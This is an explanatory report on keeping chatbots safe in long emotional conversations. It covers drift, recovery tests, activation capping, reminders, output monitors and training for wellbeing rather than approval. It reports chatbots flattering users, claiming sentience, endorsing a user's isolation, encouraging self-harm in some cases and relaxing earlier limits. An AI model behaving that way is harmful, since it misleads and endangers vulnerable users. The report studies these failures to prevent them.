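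Opus 4.5's 55-point lead over Opus 4.1 is more informative than its 91% score. Some conversations that went wrong will go better on a second attempt whichever model continues them, as Moore and colleagues found when they gave their conversations back to GPT-4o. Chance would have helped both Opus models, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. The scores also don't measure how often Claude handles a new conversation badly, because the test starts from conversations that had already taken a worrying turn with older models.

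Recovery in one area doesn't guarantee recovery in another. Anthropic ran a similar test for sycophancy, in which Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37%. These figures are hard to interpret because Anthropic did not specifically select conversations with bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. But the order of the models fits Anthropic's training choices. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which its testers sometimes found excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. A company that trains a model to recover from drift should therefore also check whether the model has started to contradict users who are right.

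### Scores for Anthropic's 2026 models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives newer results. For the multi-turn test, policy experts described a user's character, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 played that user. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. The table shows the results for suicide and self-harm, in percent.

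| Model | Single message, no system prompt | Multi-turn, no system prompt | Multi-turn, with Claude.ai's system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3 | 58 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 63 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3 | 69 | 90 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3 | 60 | 94 |

Anthropic keeps revising its tests, so the drop from Opus 4.5's 86% to Fable 5.1's 60% does not mean that Claude has become worse. *Section 8*, an online summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, gives multi-turn scores of 64% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 94% for Claude Mythos Preview, and attributes the improvement to updated graders.

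Small differences between the models in the table also mean little. Anthropic reports Fable 5.1's score as 60%, plus or minus 14 points. If that range is a 95% confidence interval, the score is based on fewer than 50 conversations.

The system prompt had a much larger effect than these margins, raising the multi-turn scores by 21 to 42 points. Fable 5.1's refusal rate for harmless single messages about suicide and self-harm rose only from zero to 0.45%. However, Anthropic revised the prompt shortly before launch to correct faults its experts had noticed, such as replies that acknowledged self-harm as a source of relief. The prompt may therefore work better on these test conversations than on ones that raise new problems.

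Outside testing gives some support for the product as a whole. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude's website and app and found that Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or changed the subject. But Nepal and colleagues found that Claude models usually stopped recommending outside help after one refusal. They tested without the consumer app's system prompt, which may explain part of the difference, but the models and scripts also differed.

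A chatbot can still drift over a long conversation even with a good system prompt. In other risk areas, Anthropic's reviewers saw Fable 5.1 sometimes relax a limit it had already set, and the company says the model needs to sustain its judgements better over long conversations. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

### OpenAI's claim of 95% reliability

OpenAI based the long conversations behind its October 2025 claim on real-world scenarios, but it did not define "reliability" in the post. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes the accompanying chart as a 40-turn evaluation. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as conversations grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable. This is good evidence of improvement, but the conversations that worry clinicians most are much longer than 40 turns.

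The missing definition makes a large difference. A 40-turn conversation contains 20 chatbot replies. If 95% of replies were safe and failures were independent, only 36% of conversations would be free of failures. If the 95% instead referred to whole conversations, about one reply in 390 would fail.

OpenAI's later results suggest that the October test was not conclusive. The improvement it announced in May 2026 implies that ChatGPT failed at least a third of a set of long test conversations about suicide and self-harm before the update. Either those tests were harder than the October ones, or the 95% score was for something easier to achieve.

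### Limiting drift inside the network

A company with access to a model's internal calculations can also try to limit drift there. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern in these activations that shows whether a model is still behaving like a helpful assistant.

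They asked three open models the same questions many times. The models answered sometimes as an ordinary assistant and sometimes in one of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a hermit or a ghost. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the assistant. This gave a direction in the space of possible activations, which they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its usual assistant character.

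Next, other language models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted towards the other end in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about whether AI is conscious. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift.

A reply's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, which accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation. Emotional disclosures moved the models away from the assistant end, and practical questions moved them back. Persona drift therefore seems reversible, at least over 15 turns. In one conversation, a model that had been playing a criminal gradually returned to its normal character as the user asked for practical explanations. It then refused the next harmful request in half the attempts.

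Across many roles, distance from the assistant end correlated moderately with harmful answers to the next question (0.39 to 0.52). But a reply far from the assistant end isn't necessarily harmful. One model was about as far from that end when playing an angel as when playing a demon, yet it was more dangerous as the demon.

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis, a method they call activation capping. If *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the axis scaled to length one and *τ* is the minimum, the software replaces *h* with

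*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position. Suppose the minimum is 10. A reply at position 12 stays as it is, because the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0. A reply at position 7 gives −3, so the software adds three units of *v* and moves it up to 10. The method works only when the software applies it to several neighbouring layers at once.

In two of the models, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the harmful answers came from prompts that told the model to play a dangerous character, which is not how most people in distress talk to a chatbot.

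The evidence on vulnerable users consists of a few example conversations. In one, a simulated user had become attached to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, no longer wanted to talk to anyone else and spoke of leaving the world behind. The model endorsed this. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, the model recognised serious distress and suggested contact with other people. A real user might have responded differently to the safer replies, and Lu and colleagues do not present those replies as the best way to respond.

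Capping needs little extra computing power, but developers who access a model through another company's API normally can't use it. None of the three models was among the strongest available. In a companion app, the first sign that the limit is too strict would probably be that the character keeps lapsing into sounding like an office assistant.

### Repeating the instructions

Any developer can insert a short reminder of the chatbot's instructions just before the user's latest message. In an experiment by Kalinich and colleagues, the reminder recovered most of the lost detection in therapy transcripts but much less of it after adversarial text.

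A 100-word reminder adds about a tenth of a cent to each reply at $8 per million input tokens, the price given in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The software should remove each reminder once the model has replied, so that old copies don't fill the transcript.

Users' complaints about Anthropic's "long conversation reminder" for Claude show how this remedy can fail. According to Codependent AI, a blog about relationships with AI companions, the software adds it to a user's message when the conversation passes a certain length or a classifier flags something. A copy posted online includes instructions to avoid supporting self-destructive behaviour, but also to skip flattery and use emojis only if the user asks. Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, complains that the reminder turns Claude from a collaborator into a hostile critic and makes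 users feel watched.

These are individual complaints, so they don't show how many users object. They are consistent with the reminder's design, though, because a reminder that arrives late and contains style rules will change the chatbot's manner mid-conversation. Someone who has just confided something painful could easily take the change as a judgement on them.

Fitzgerald proposes hiding such safeguards from the user, but that would not help if the user can still feel the change in tone. A better solution is to send the model the same reminder from the first message onward, so that there is no sudden change. The reminder should be limited to safety, though it can also tell the model to keep the tone of the conversation. Extra instructions for a crisis should depend on what the user has written, because a long conversation is not in itself a sign of illness.

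### A separate monitor

A monitor is a second model that checks the conversation while the chatbot talks to the user. One example, Sword Health's system, made responses to risk more appropriate, although the chatbots tested without it had no crisis instructions.

A monitor can also lose accuracy if it has to read a very long transcript. It is safer to give it about the last 20 turns, plus a saved list of what the user has disclosed about suicide or self-harm and what the chatbot has refused to do. If the chatbot refused to write a farewell note at turn 40 but starts writing one at turn 190, the monitor can compare the draft with the earlier refusal and block the note before the user sees it.

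Each check costs money, and checking a draft also delays the reply. Slow answers and abrupt changes of subject are signs that a monitor is too strict. It is harder to notice when a monitor is too lax, because the conversation seems normal until someone reads it afterwards. The developer therefore needs to review some conversations that the monitor did not flag.

### Switching to another model

When a conversation becomes sensitive, the software can pass it to a model that handles such conversations more safely. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was doing this.

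Anthropic's recovery test is the closest evidence for this remedy, because in both cases a model continues a conversation that contains another model's mistakes. A developer should choose the replacement model by how well it recovers a conversation that has gone wrong rather than by its single-message score.

The second model may cost more, and it will probably write differently. If users ask why the chatbot has changed or start repeating themselves, the switch was probably too abrupt. Developers also have to decide whether to tell users about the switch. When Fable 5 passes a request about cybersecurity or biology to an older model, Anthropic's apps tell the user which model handled it. Someone who has just mentioned suicide could read a similar notice as a rejection. Developers can explain the practice before the first conversation, mark the switch with a small label, and instruct the new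 model to respond first to what the user just said.

### Summarising or restarting the conversation

The software can replace the older part of a conversation with a summary, or start with an empty transcript. This removes bad replies that the model might imitate and makes its instructions a larger share of the text it reads.

GPT-5.4 replied more safely when the context was short, and replacing a single bad reply also helped, which suggests that a fresh start could help. But if the user's latest message has as much influence as Lu and colleagues found, a fresh start will do little for someone whose next message is just as desperate.

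A summary can also delete the warning signs the chatbot most needs, or preserve the effects of drift. If the chatbot has spent an hour agreeing that a user should cut off their family, the summary might record this as the user's settled plan, which the model would then treat as fact. The summary should keep the user's statements about risk in their own words, with dates, and leave out the chatbot's opinions. When a summary fails, the chatbot usually asks about something the user has already explained, which is especially hurtful if the subject was a suicide attempt.

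Shorter transcripts also save money. At Fable 5.2's price, a transcript of 24,000 words (about 32,000 tokens) adds roughly 26 cents to each reply, before any discount for stored text. Cutting the transcript to 3,000 words reduces this to about 3 cents.

### Break reminders and session limits

OpenAI has added gentle reminders to take a break during long sessions. A break doesn't change the transcript, so a user who returns to the same chat an hour later will find the chatbot in the same state. The reminders are still worthwhile as a remedy for overuse. Morrin points out that compulsive use and lost sleep can harm people even when no single reply is unsafe.

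Users may not welcome such advice. Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (May 2026) described Claude giving it unprompted, for reasons that even Anthropic did not seem to understand fully. It will irritate a person working a night shift, and someone alone with suicidal thoughts at three in the morning could hear it as a request to leave. The software should therefore hold back break reminders after any recent sign of risk.

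A session limit is stricter because it ends the conversation. Microsoft temporarily introduced one in 2023 after its Bing chatbot crossed boundaries late in a long conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose. The company acknowledged that longer conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone.

A limit on conversation length is very easy to build and prevents very long transcripts, but most of the decline in safety in Salmani and Lewis's tests happened within the first dozen messages. A limit low enough to prevent that decline would make the chatbot useless for most purposes. A determined user can also open a new chat, where the earlier warning signs may be missing.

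The greater danger is that the limit cuts someone off during a crisis. Morrin notes that patients tend to do worse when psychotherapy ends too early, and that an unplanned disconnection from a crisis line can interrupt efforts to calm the caller. These findings are reasons not to assume that a chatbot's limit is safe, though they don't prove that it does harm. A product that needs a limit should warn users well before they reach it and suspend it when there are signs of risk.

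### A choice for a small developer

Suppose three people run a journaling app on a model they rent from a large company. They can't retrain the model or change its activations, and some of their users' conversations run past 300 turns. They could combine the remedies like this:

1. Write crisis instructions into the system prompt. In Anthropic's tests, this brought the largest gain of any remedy open to a small team. Anthropic itself encourages developers who build on its models to add such safeguards.
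2. Repeat the most important 100 words before every user message, starting with the first.
3. Have a cheaper model check each new message against the last 20 turns and the saved list of disclosures and refusals. When it flags a risk, the software adds instructions for that situation.
4. Replace older messages with a summary after about 100 turns, but keep the user's statements about risk word for word. The money this saves can help pay for the monitor.
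5. Show break reminders only when there has been no recent sign of risk, and set no session limit.

A team that can afford a stronger model can send flagged conversations to it. The team should first test how well the model continues some of the app's own failed conversations, using them with the users' permission.

The first two steps take perhaps a day. The monitor takes longer because the team has to collect labelled examples and choose a threshold. The team should still not launch the app without it, because crisis instructions help only if the chatbot detects that they apply, and the team would otherwise have no way to catch the conversations in which it doesn't.

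## Training for long-term wellbeing instead of approval or time spent

Instructions and monitors can correct a chatbot's habits, but many of those habits come from training, where a company decides which replies to reward. If the company rewards whatever users like at the time, the model can learn to agree with them too readily and to encourage them to become attached to it. Both problems can develop without a crisis, even if every reply would pass an ordinary safety test.

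### How approval becomes a habit

In reinforcement learning, developers refine a model by scoring its replies to a message with one or more reward signals, then adjusting the model so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A reward signal might check whether an answer is correct, or predict whether users would give it a thumbs-up.

Suppose a user writes that their sister forgot their birthday and that they want to cut her off. One reply agrees that the sister clearly doesn't care. Another sympathises and asks whether the two have spoken since. If 70% of users approve of the first reply and 60% of the second, training on approval makes the first kind more common, including in conversations about other topics. Users rate the reply within seconds, so the rating can't reflect whether the user and their sister are on speaking terms a month later.

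Clicks and return visits have a different fault, which is that they can fall when a user's life improves. A company that counts visits would record a loss if a user made up with their sister and stopped writing about her, and a success if a user fell out with the whole family and wrote every night. A company can create the same problem without using visits as a training reward if it tests several finished models and releases the one that brings the most people back.

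### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24, 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the company believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

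OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the sycophantic update. The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the automated and A/B test results over their concerns, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of user approval that OpenAI had just added to the training.

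By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o the next day, which took about 24 hours. It promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target, but people can stay satisfied with something that does them no good.

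### Adding later wellbeing to the objective

A developer can write the alternative as a formula. If *A* is users' immediate approval, *W* is the later change in their wellbeing and *w* is the weight the developer gives to that change, the score for a way of replying is

*A* + *w* · *W*

Suppose an agreeable chatbot scores 0.90 for approval and −1 for later wellbeing, while a candid one scores 0.82 and +1. If the total score is approval plus *w* times wellbeing, their totals are 0.90 − *w* and 0.82 + *w*. When *w* is zero, the agreeable chatbot scores higher by 0.08. The candid one scores higher when 2*w* is greater than 0.08, or *w* is above 0.04. When *w* is 0.1, the candid chatbot scores 0.92 and the agreeable one 0.80.

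The threshold is the approval lost divided by the wellbeing gained, here 0.08 / 2 = 0.04. It is low because the example assumes a large difference in wellbeing. If the two chatbots scored −0.1 and +0.1 instead, the weight would have to exceed 0.4. If candour made no difference to wellbeing, no weight would be high enough. The choice of chatbot therefore depends on *W*, which is much harder to measure than approval.

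### Why later wellbeing is hard to measure

In one month, a user may receive 300 replies, start a new job and stop taking a medicine. If they then feel better, nobody can tell which of these helped, let alone which reply. A company can still compare two versions of a chatbot by randomly assigning users to them, because other influences then tend to even out between the groups.

Such comparisons need many people. Suppose one version improves wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations more than the other (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread). To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the company needs about 6,300 completed surveys per version. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users again after about a year, and only 37% responded. At that rate, the company would have to enrol about 17,000 people per version.

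Missing responses can also distort the result. Suppose half of a chatbot's users get better and half get worse by the same amount, and 40% of those who improve answer the survey but only 20% of those who get worse do. Two-thirds of the answers will come from people who improved, and a chatbot with no average benefit will look helpful. Users who have died or are in hospital don't answer at all.

An average can hide serious harm even if everyone responds. If 99% of users gain 0.02 standard deviations and 1% lose a full standard deviation, the average still rises. This matters because a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, as *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) found after analysing more than 3 million conversations. A developer should therefore set a separate limit on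 harm to the users who do worst.

Finally, a model trained on survey answers could learn to get better answers without improving users' lives, for example by telling users every evening how much progress they have made.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of whether short-term appeal predicts later benefit. The researchers adjusted the activations of Llama 3.1 70B to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have experiences of their own. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version and to discussing either personal matters or politics. Participants were asked to talk to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks,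 and 89% completed the study.

In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had grown to like the cold versions more. Ratings from a single conversation, which developers often use for training, therefore exaggerate how much people will like a warm chatbot later.

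Attachment changed in the opposite direction. People who talked to a warm version felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They were also more interested in using AI for companionship in future. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person develops this pattern. The pattern resembles an early sign of dependence but is not a diagnosis.

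The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the chatbot's warmth caused these differences. But warmth had no measurable effect on emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The estimated effect was zero, with a plausible range of -0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations.

Averaged over the month, the warm versions were 7.4 points more engaging, or 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the cold versions were better for wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations, the most that the range allows, the formula would favour them only if a developer gave wellbeing a weight above about 1.5. If there was no difference in wellbeing, the formula would favour the warm versions at any weight, even though they make people more attached. A developer who considers attachment a risk in itself would have to add a separate term for it. The trial also varied warmth, not agreement,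 so sycophancy could be worse for wellbeing than warmth.

People who discussed personal matters with the chatbot ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once. Talking about feelings may therefore have replaced something more useful rather than doing harm, although the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

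### Heavy use and loneliness

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a similar trial with ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 people who were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, each combining text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

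People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the month. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk, averaging from 1 to 28 minutes a day. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a breakup in the second week might have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT. Average loneliness fell slightly during the trial, but without a group that used no chatbot, the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, was responsible.

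Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to use voice or text, which gives firmer evidence about how the two compare. After adjusting for time spent, they found that people in both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. But voice led people to talk for longer (about 6 minutes a day compared with just over 4 for text), so adjusting for time removes part of its effect. The advantages also faded among heavy users.

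Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users for much longer. They surveyed 1,182 people and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months, when 108 had stopped using the app. People who used the companions intensively at the start tended to continue, and those who continued saw other people less and had lower wellbeing. These links were weak. For someone whose early use was one standard deviation above average, the continued use that tended to follow was associated with wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later.

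Zhang and colleagues interpret the pattern as displacement, in which time with a companion chatbot replaces time with people. But they measured later chatbot use, time with people and later wellbeing in the same survey. A person who became depressed during the year might have withdrawn from friends first and then turned to the chatbot, which would produce the same pattern.

AI companions can relieve loneliness for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which they did so after single conversations and over a week, about as well as a conversation with a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with an AI companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly chosen peer, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. A chatbot may therefore comfort someone in the short term but help less over a month than getting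 to know another person would.

### Trials of chatbots built to improve mental health

Chatbots designed to improve mental health have produced better results than general chatbot use. In 2025, Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, which they had trained on therapy dialogues prepared by experts. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* describes that trial. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) tested Mindsurf, an app based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied Flourish, an app that encourages students to connect with other people. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy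 app called ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT and with no chatbot.

| Chatbot | Participants and length | Compared with | Main result | Dropout or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 adults with clinical-level symptoms; 4 weeks, then follow-up at 8 | Waiting list | Depression scores fell by 6.1 points, compared with 2.6 | 7 people withdrew within 8 weeks |
| Mindsurf | 1,964 Mexican women in distress; 6 months | Waiting list | Mental health better by 0.29 standard deviations | Fewer than 10% still used the app at 6 months |
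| Flourish | 486 American students; 6 weeks | Waiting list | Less loneliness and more belonging; no clear change in depression or anxiety | Average use of 3.5 days a week |
| ChatMind and ChatGPT | 147 adults; 3 weeks | No chatbot | Depression lower by 0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations | 39% and 62% completed all nine sessions |

All four trials assigned people at random, so they provide evidence that access to these chatbots caused the improvements, but they do not show which feature was responsible. The participants knew whether they had access and reported their own symptoms, so hope and attention may explain part of the gain. None of the trials had suicide attempts as a main outcome.

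Staff also checked Therabot's replies after it sent them, and contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct something the chatbot had written. The trial therefore tested a supervised chatbot, and the same model might do worse without staff.

The Mindsurf trial is the most useful for deciding what to reward. The share of participants using the app fell from 82% in the first week to 36% at two months, yet the benefits lasted for six months. A company that judged the app by how many people kept opening it would have called it a failure. Angelucci and colleagues also randomly extended some women's access from three months to six, which raised their use of the app by 39% but brought no further improvement. The women who benefited most were not the heaviest users, and many kept up habits the app had taught them, such as better sleep routines.

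Access to Mindsurf also made women 35% more likely to have attended psychotherapy in the previous month, so the app did not replace human care. But Angelucci and colleagues point to a commercial problem, because most of the benefit seems to come in the first weeks and a subscription business earns money only if people keep subscribing.

The evidence conflicts on whether a chatbot needs special training to help. Kuta and colleagues found no difference between ChatMind and ChatGPT, but with 44 and 60 people in those groups, they could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that a purpose-built counselling chatbot reduced depression and anxiety more than ChatGPT did over 28 days.

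### How agreement reinforces delusions

The same tendency to agree can strengthen a delusion. If a user proposes a theory of faster-than-light travel, a chatbot may restate it in grander terms and call it original. A friend would probably ask to see the calculation, or ask how the user has been sleeping.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), a team led by Stanford researchers, studied how such conversations develop. They analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labelled the messages using 28 categories, such as delusional thinking or a chatbot's claim to be sentient. The chatbots attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%.

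The paper's overall figure for sycophancy is less informative. The paper puts it above 70% of chatbot messages in one place and above 80% in another, and it includes replies that only summarise what the user said, which a good counsellor also does. Many participants came from a support group or had appeared in news reports, so none of these rates apply to ordinary users.

The chatbots were also unreliable when these users were in danger. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases.

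Moore and colleagues found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may both talk for longer and become romantic. Either possibility is a danger for training, because if a company used old conversations to build a reward signal that predicts length, the signal would favour declarations of love whether or not they had prolonged those conversations.

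Companies can make chatbots reinforce delusions less, as they did with the newest models Transluce tested. Transluce used simulated users, so the tests didn't measure how many real people became less deluded.

### OpenAI's measure of emotional reliance

OpenAI's guide treats attachment as emotional reliance when it seems exclusive and detracts from the rest of the user's life. By this definition, an hour of conversation every evening is not a problem in itself, but it becomes one if the user stops seeing friends or misses work because of it.

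In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a new version of GPT-5 followed the guide in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about reliance, compared with 50% for the August version. Undesired replies therefore fell from 50% to 3%, a reduction of 94%. When clinicians compared the new version with GPT-4o on 507 replies, they found a smaller reduction, 42%. The two comparisons used different older models, so the figures need not match, but the gap is a reason to treat the 97% with caution, because a model can learn to satisfy the guide it was trained on without improving as much by clinicians' judgment.

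In OpenAI's example of the behaviour it wants, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The chatbot thanks them, says it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them," and asks what makes these conversations easier. The question is the most useful part because the answer might be shyness, a bullying colleague or a recent bereavement, and each calls for different help. A chatbot that only recited the value of friendship could make a lonely person feel scolded.

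These figures all describe ChatGPT's replies. To test whether the new replies also reduce reliance, OpenAI could ask users some months later how often they see friends and whether they have neglected anything because of ChatGPT.

### Warmth and pushback

Anthropic's results suggest that a company can reduce sycophancy so much that users become uncomfortable. Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of possibly sycophantic conversations, compared with 10% for Opus 4.5, but its pushback was stronger and sometimes excessive. Anthropic attributes the difference to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy.

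Opus 4.5 did much better in a second test, which used simulated conversations that started from scratch. Both models scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. Opus 4.5 is apparently good at not becoming sycophantic but less good at reversing sycophancy that is already in the transcript. Users who return to a conversation that has already gone wrong need the model to be able to reverse it.

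More pushback is not always better, because some users are right. Suppose pushback raises a user's wellbeing by 1 point when the user is mistaken and lowers it by 0.5 points when the user is right. A chatbot that always pushes back then does more good than harm only if more than a third of its users are mistaken. To do better, it has to tell which users are mistaken, which takes knowledge and judgement as well as firmness.

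The trade-off between warmth and honesty may also be smaller than it appears, because warmth depends mostly on a reply's tone and sycophancy on its content. "I can hear how much this hurt, and I don't think she meant it the way you took it" is both warm and candid. Developers often collect one overall rating per reply, which combines tone and content. If raters scored warmth and accuracy separately, developers could make a model more honest without making it colder by rewarding replies that do well on both.

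### What a developer can reward instead

Expert-written rubrics, such as OpenAI's guides, are the easiest alternative to start with. A rubric score is available immediately and applies to a single reply, so it works with ordinary reinforcement learning. More than 170 clinicians contributed to OpenAI's October 2025 work, some by writing model replies and others by rating or analysing them. But a rubric reflects what experts expect to help, and they often disagree about replies, so developers need to check it against what later happens to users.

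Follow-up surveys can provide that check. A company could ask a random sample of consenting users about sleep, mood and time with other people when they join and again after one, three and six months. Angelucci and colleagues suggest collecting such outcomes by text message, which is quick and cheap. Text messages also reach people who have stopped opening the app, so the results don't cover only those who stayed. Surveys are too slow and noisy to score individual replies, but a company can use them to decide which of two models to release.

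Delayed rewards feed later outcomes back into training. In the simplest version, every reply a user received during the month gets credit for that user's improvement, which makes it hard to distinguish the useful replies from hundreds of others. A more practical approach is to train a separate model to predict later wellbeing from a conversation and use its prediction as an immediate reward. The predictor can easily reward things that accompany recovery without causing it. For example, if people who mention jogging tend to recover, it may reward the chatbot for bringing up jogging, even if that doesn't help users. To reduce this risk, the company can train the predictor on differences in wellbeing between users randomly assigned to different versions of the chatbot. It should also repeat the surveys after each round of training to check whether the predictions still hold.

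A developer could also reward the chatbot for encouraging relationships outside the chat. Users in the Flourish trial became less lonely, which fits this idea, but the researchers did not compare the app with a version that lacked the encouragement. Two of the study's six authors work for the company and a third owns shares in it. Reminding users that relationships matter may achieve little by itself. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the text version of ChatGPT mentioned the value of human connection in about 23% of its messages, more than either voice version, yet its users ended up slightly lonelier. Helping someone write to an old friend is probably more useful than telling them that friends matter. The reward should also depend on the user's situation, because more contact with a violent partner, for example, is not an improvement.

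With user-set goals, the person decides what counts as progress. For example, someone might tell the chatbot that they want to phone their brother every week and stop chatting after midnight. The developer can then reward replies that help with those goals, and the user can report whether they met the goals. This approach suits people whose idea of a good life differs from the developer's. It fails when the goal is part of an illness, such as extreme weight loss for someone with an eating disorder, so the expert rubric still has to set limits.

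For a first version, a company could train on rubrics, let users add goals within the rubrics' limits, and use surveys to choose between finished models. It could wait to use delayed rewards until it has enough survey data to test its predictions. Thumbs-up ratings would remain useful for finding factual errors and broken features, but they should not outweigh the other signals.

### Who decides what is good for users

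To train a chatbot for wellbeing, a company has to decide what wellbeing is, and critics can reasonably call this paternalism. A few hundred employees would set the aims of a system that hundreds of millions of people confide in. The company also has a financial interest in the definition. It could choose one that makes its most devoted customers appear to be doing well, or claim that a cheaper, colder model is for their own good. People also want different things from a chatbot, and an 80-year-old widower who enjoys his evenings with one may not want it to suggest a social club.

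Some proposals would greatly restrict users' choices. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* recommends that policymakers prevent chatbots from forming romantic or platonic relationships with users. It draws partly on Moore and colleagues' study of 19 people who experienced delusions. Those cases justify protecting users who show signs of delusion, but they are weak evidence for barring all adults from friendships with chatbots.

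One response to the objection is that no neutral alternative exists. A company that trains on thumbs-up ratings has also chosen what to value: how people feel a few seconds after reading a reply. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks ratings simply give people what they want, but it does not show that a company's own idea of wellbeing is any better.

Another reply is to rely on what users would choose on reflection. Many people who enjoy flattery would not choose an adviser who flatters them, and participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial liked the colder versions more as the weeks passed. But people's preferences depend partly on what they have been using. In the same trial, a month with a warm chatbot increased people's wish for AI companionship, so asking them afterwards would partly measure the effect of the product. A company can reduce this effect by asking users about their goals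 before heavy use begins and again after a break.

The objection is also weaker against a chatbot that states its opinion than against one that covertly steers the user. If a chatbot says "I think you're being unfair to your sister", the user can reject that opinion and decide for themselves what to do. But a chatbot manipulates the user if it quietly makes conversations about the sister less pleasant so that the user will call her, even if the call goes well. A company that trains for wellbeing should therefore publish the outcomes it rewards and have the chatbot explain its suggestions openly.

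Giving users more control can also help. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that one default cannot suit everyone. It promised a choice of personalities and said it was exploring ways to use broader, democratic feedback. Kirk and colleagues support user choice but warn that even choosing a tone can change whether people regard a chatbot as a tool or a friend, so the menu should explain the possible effects of a warmer setting.

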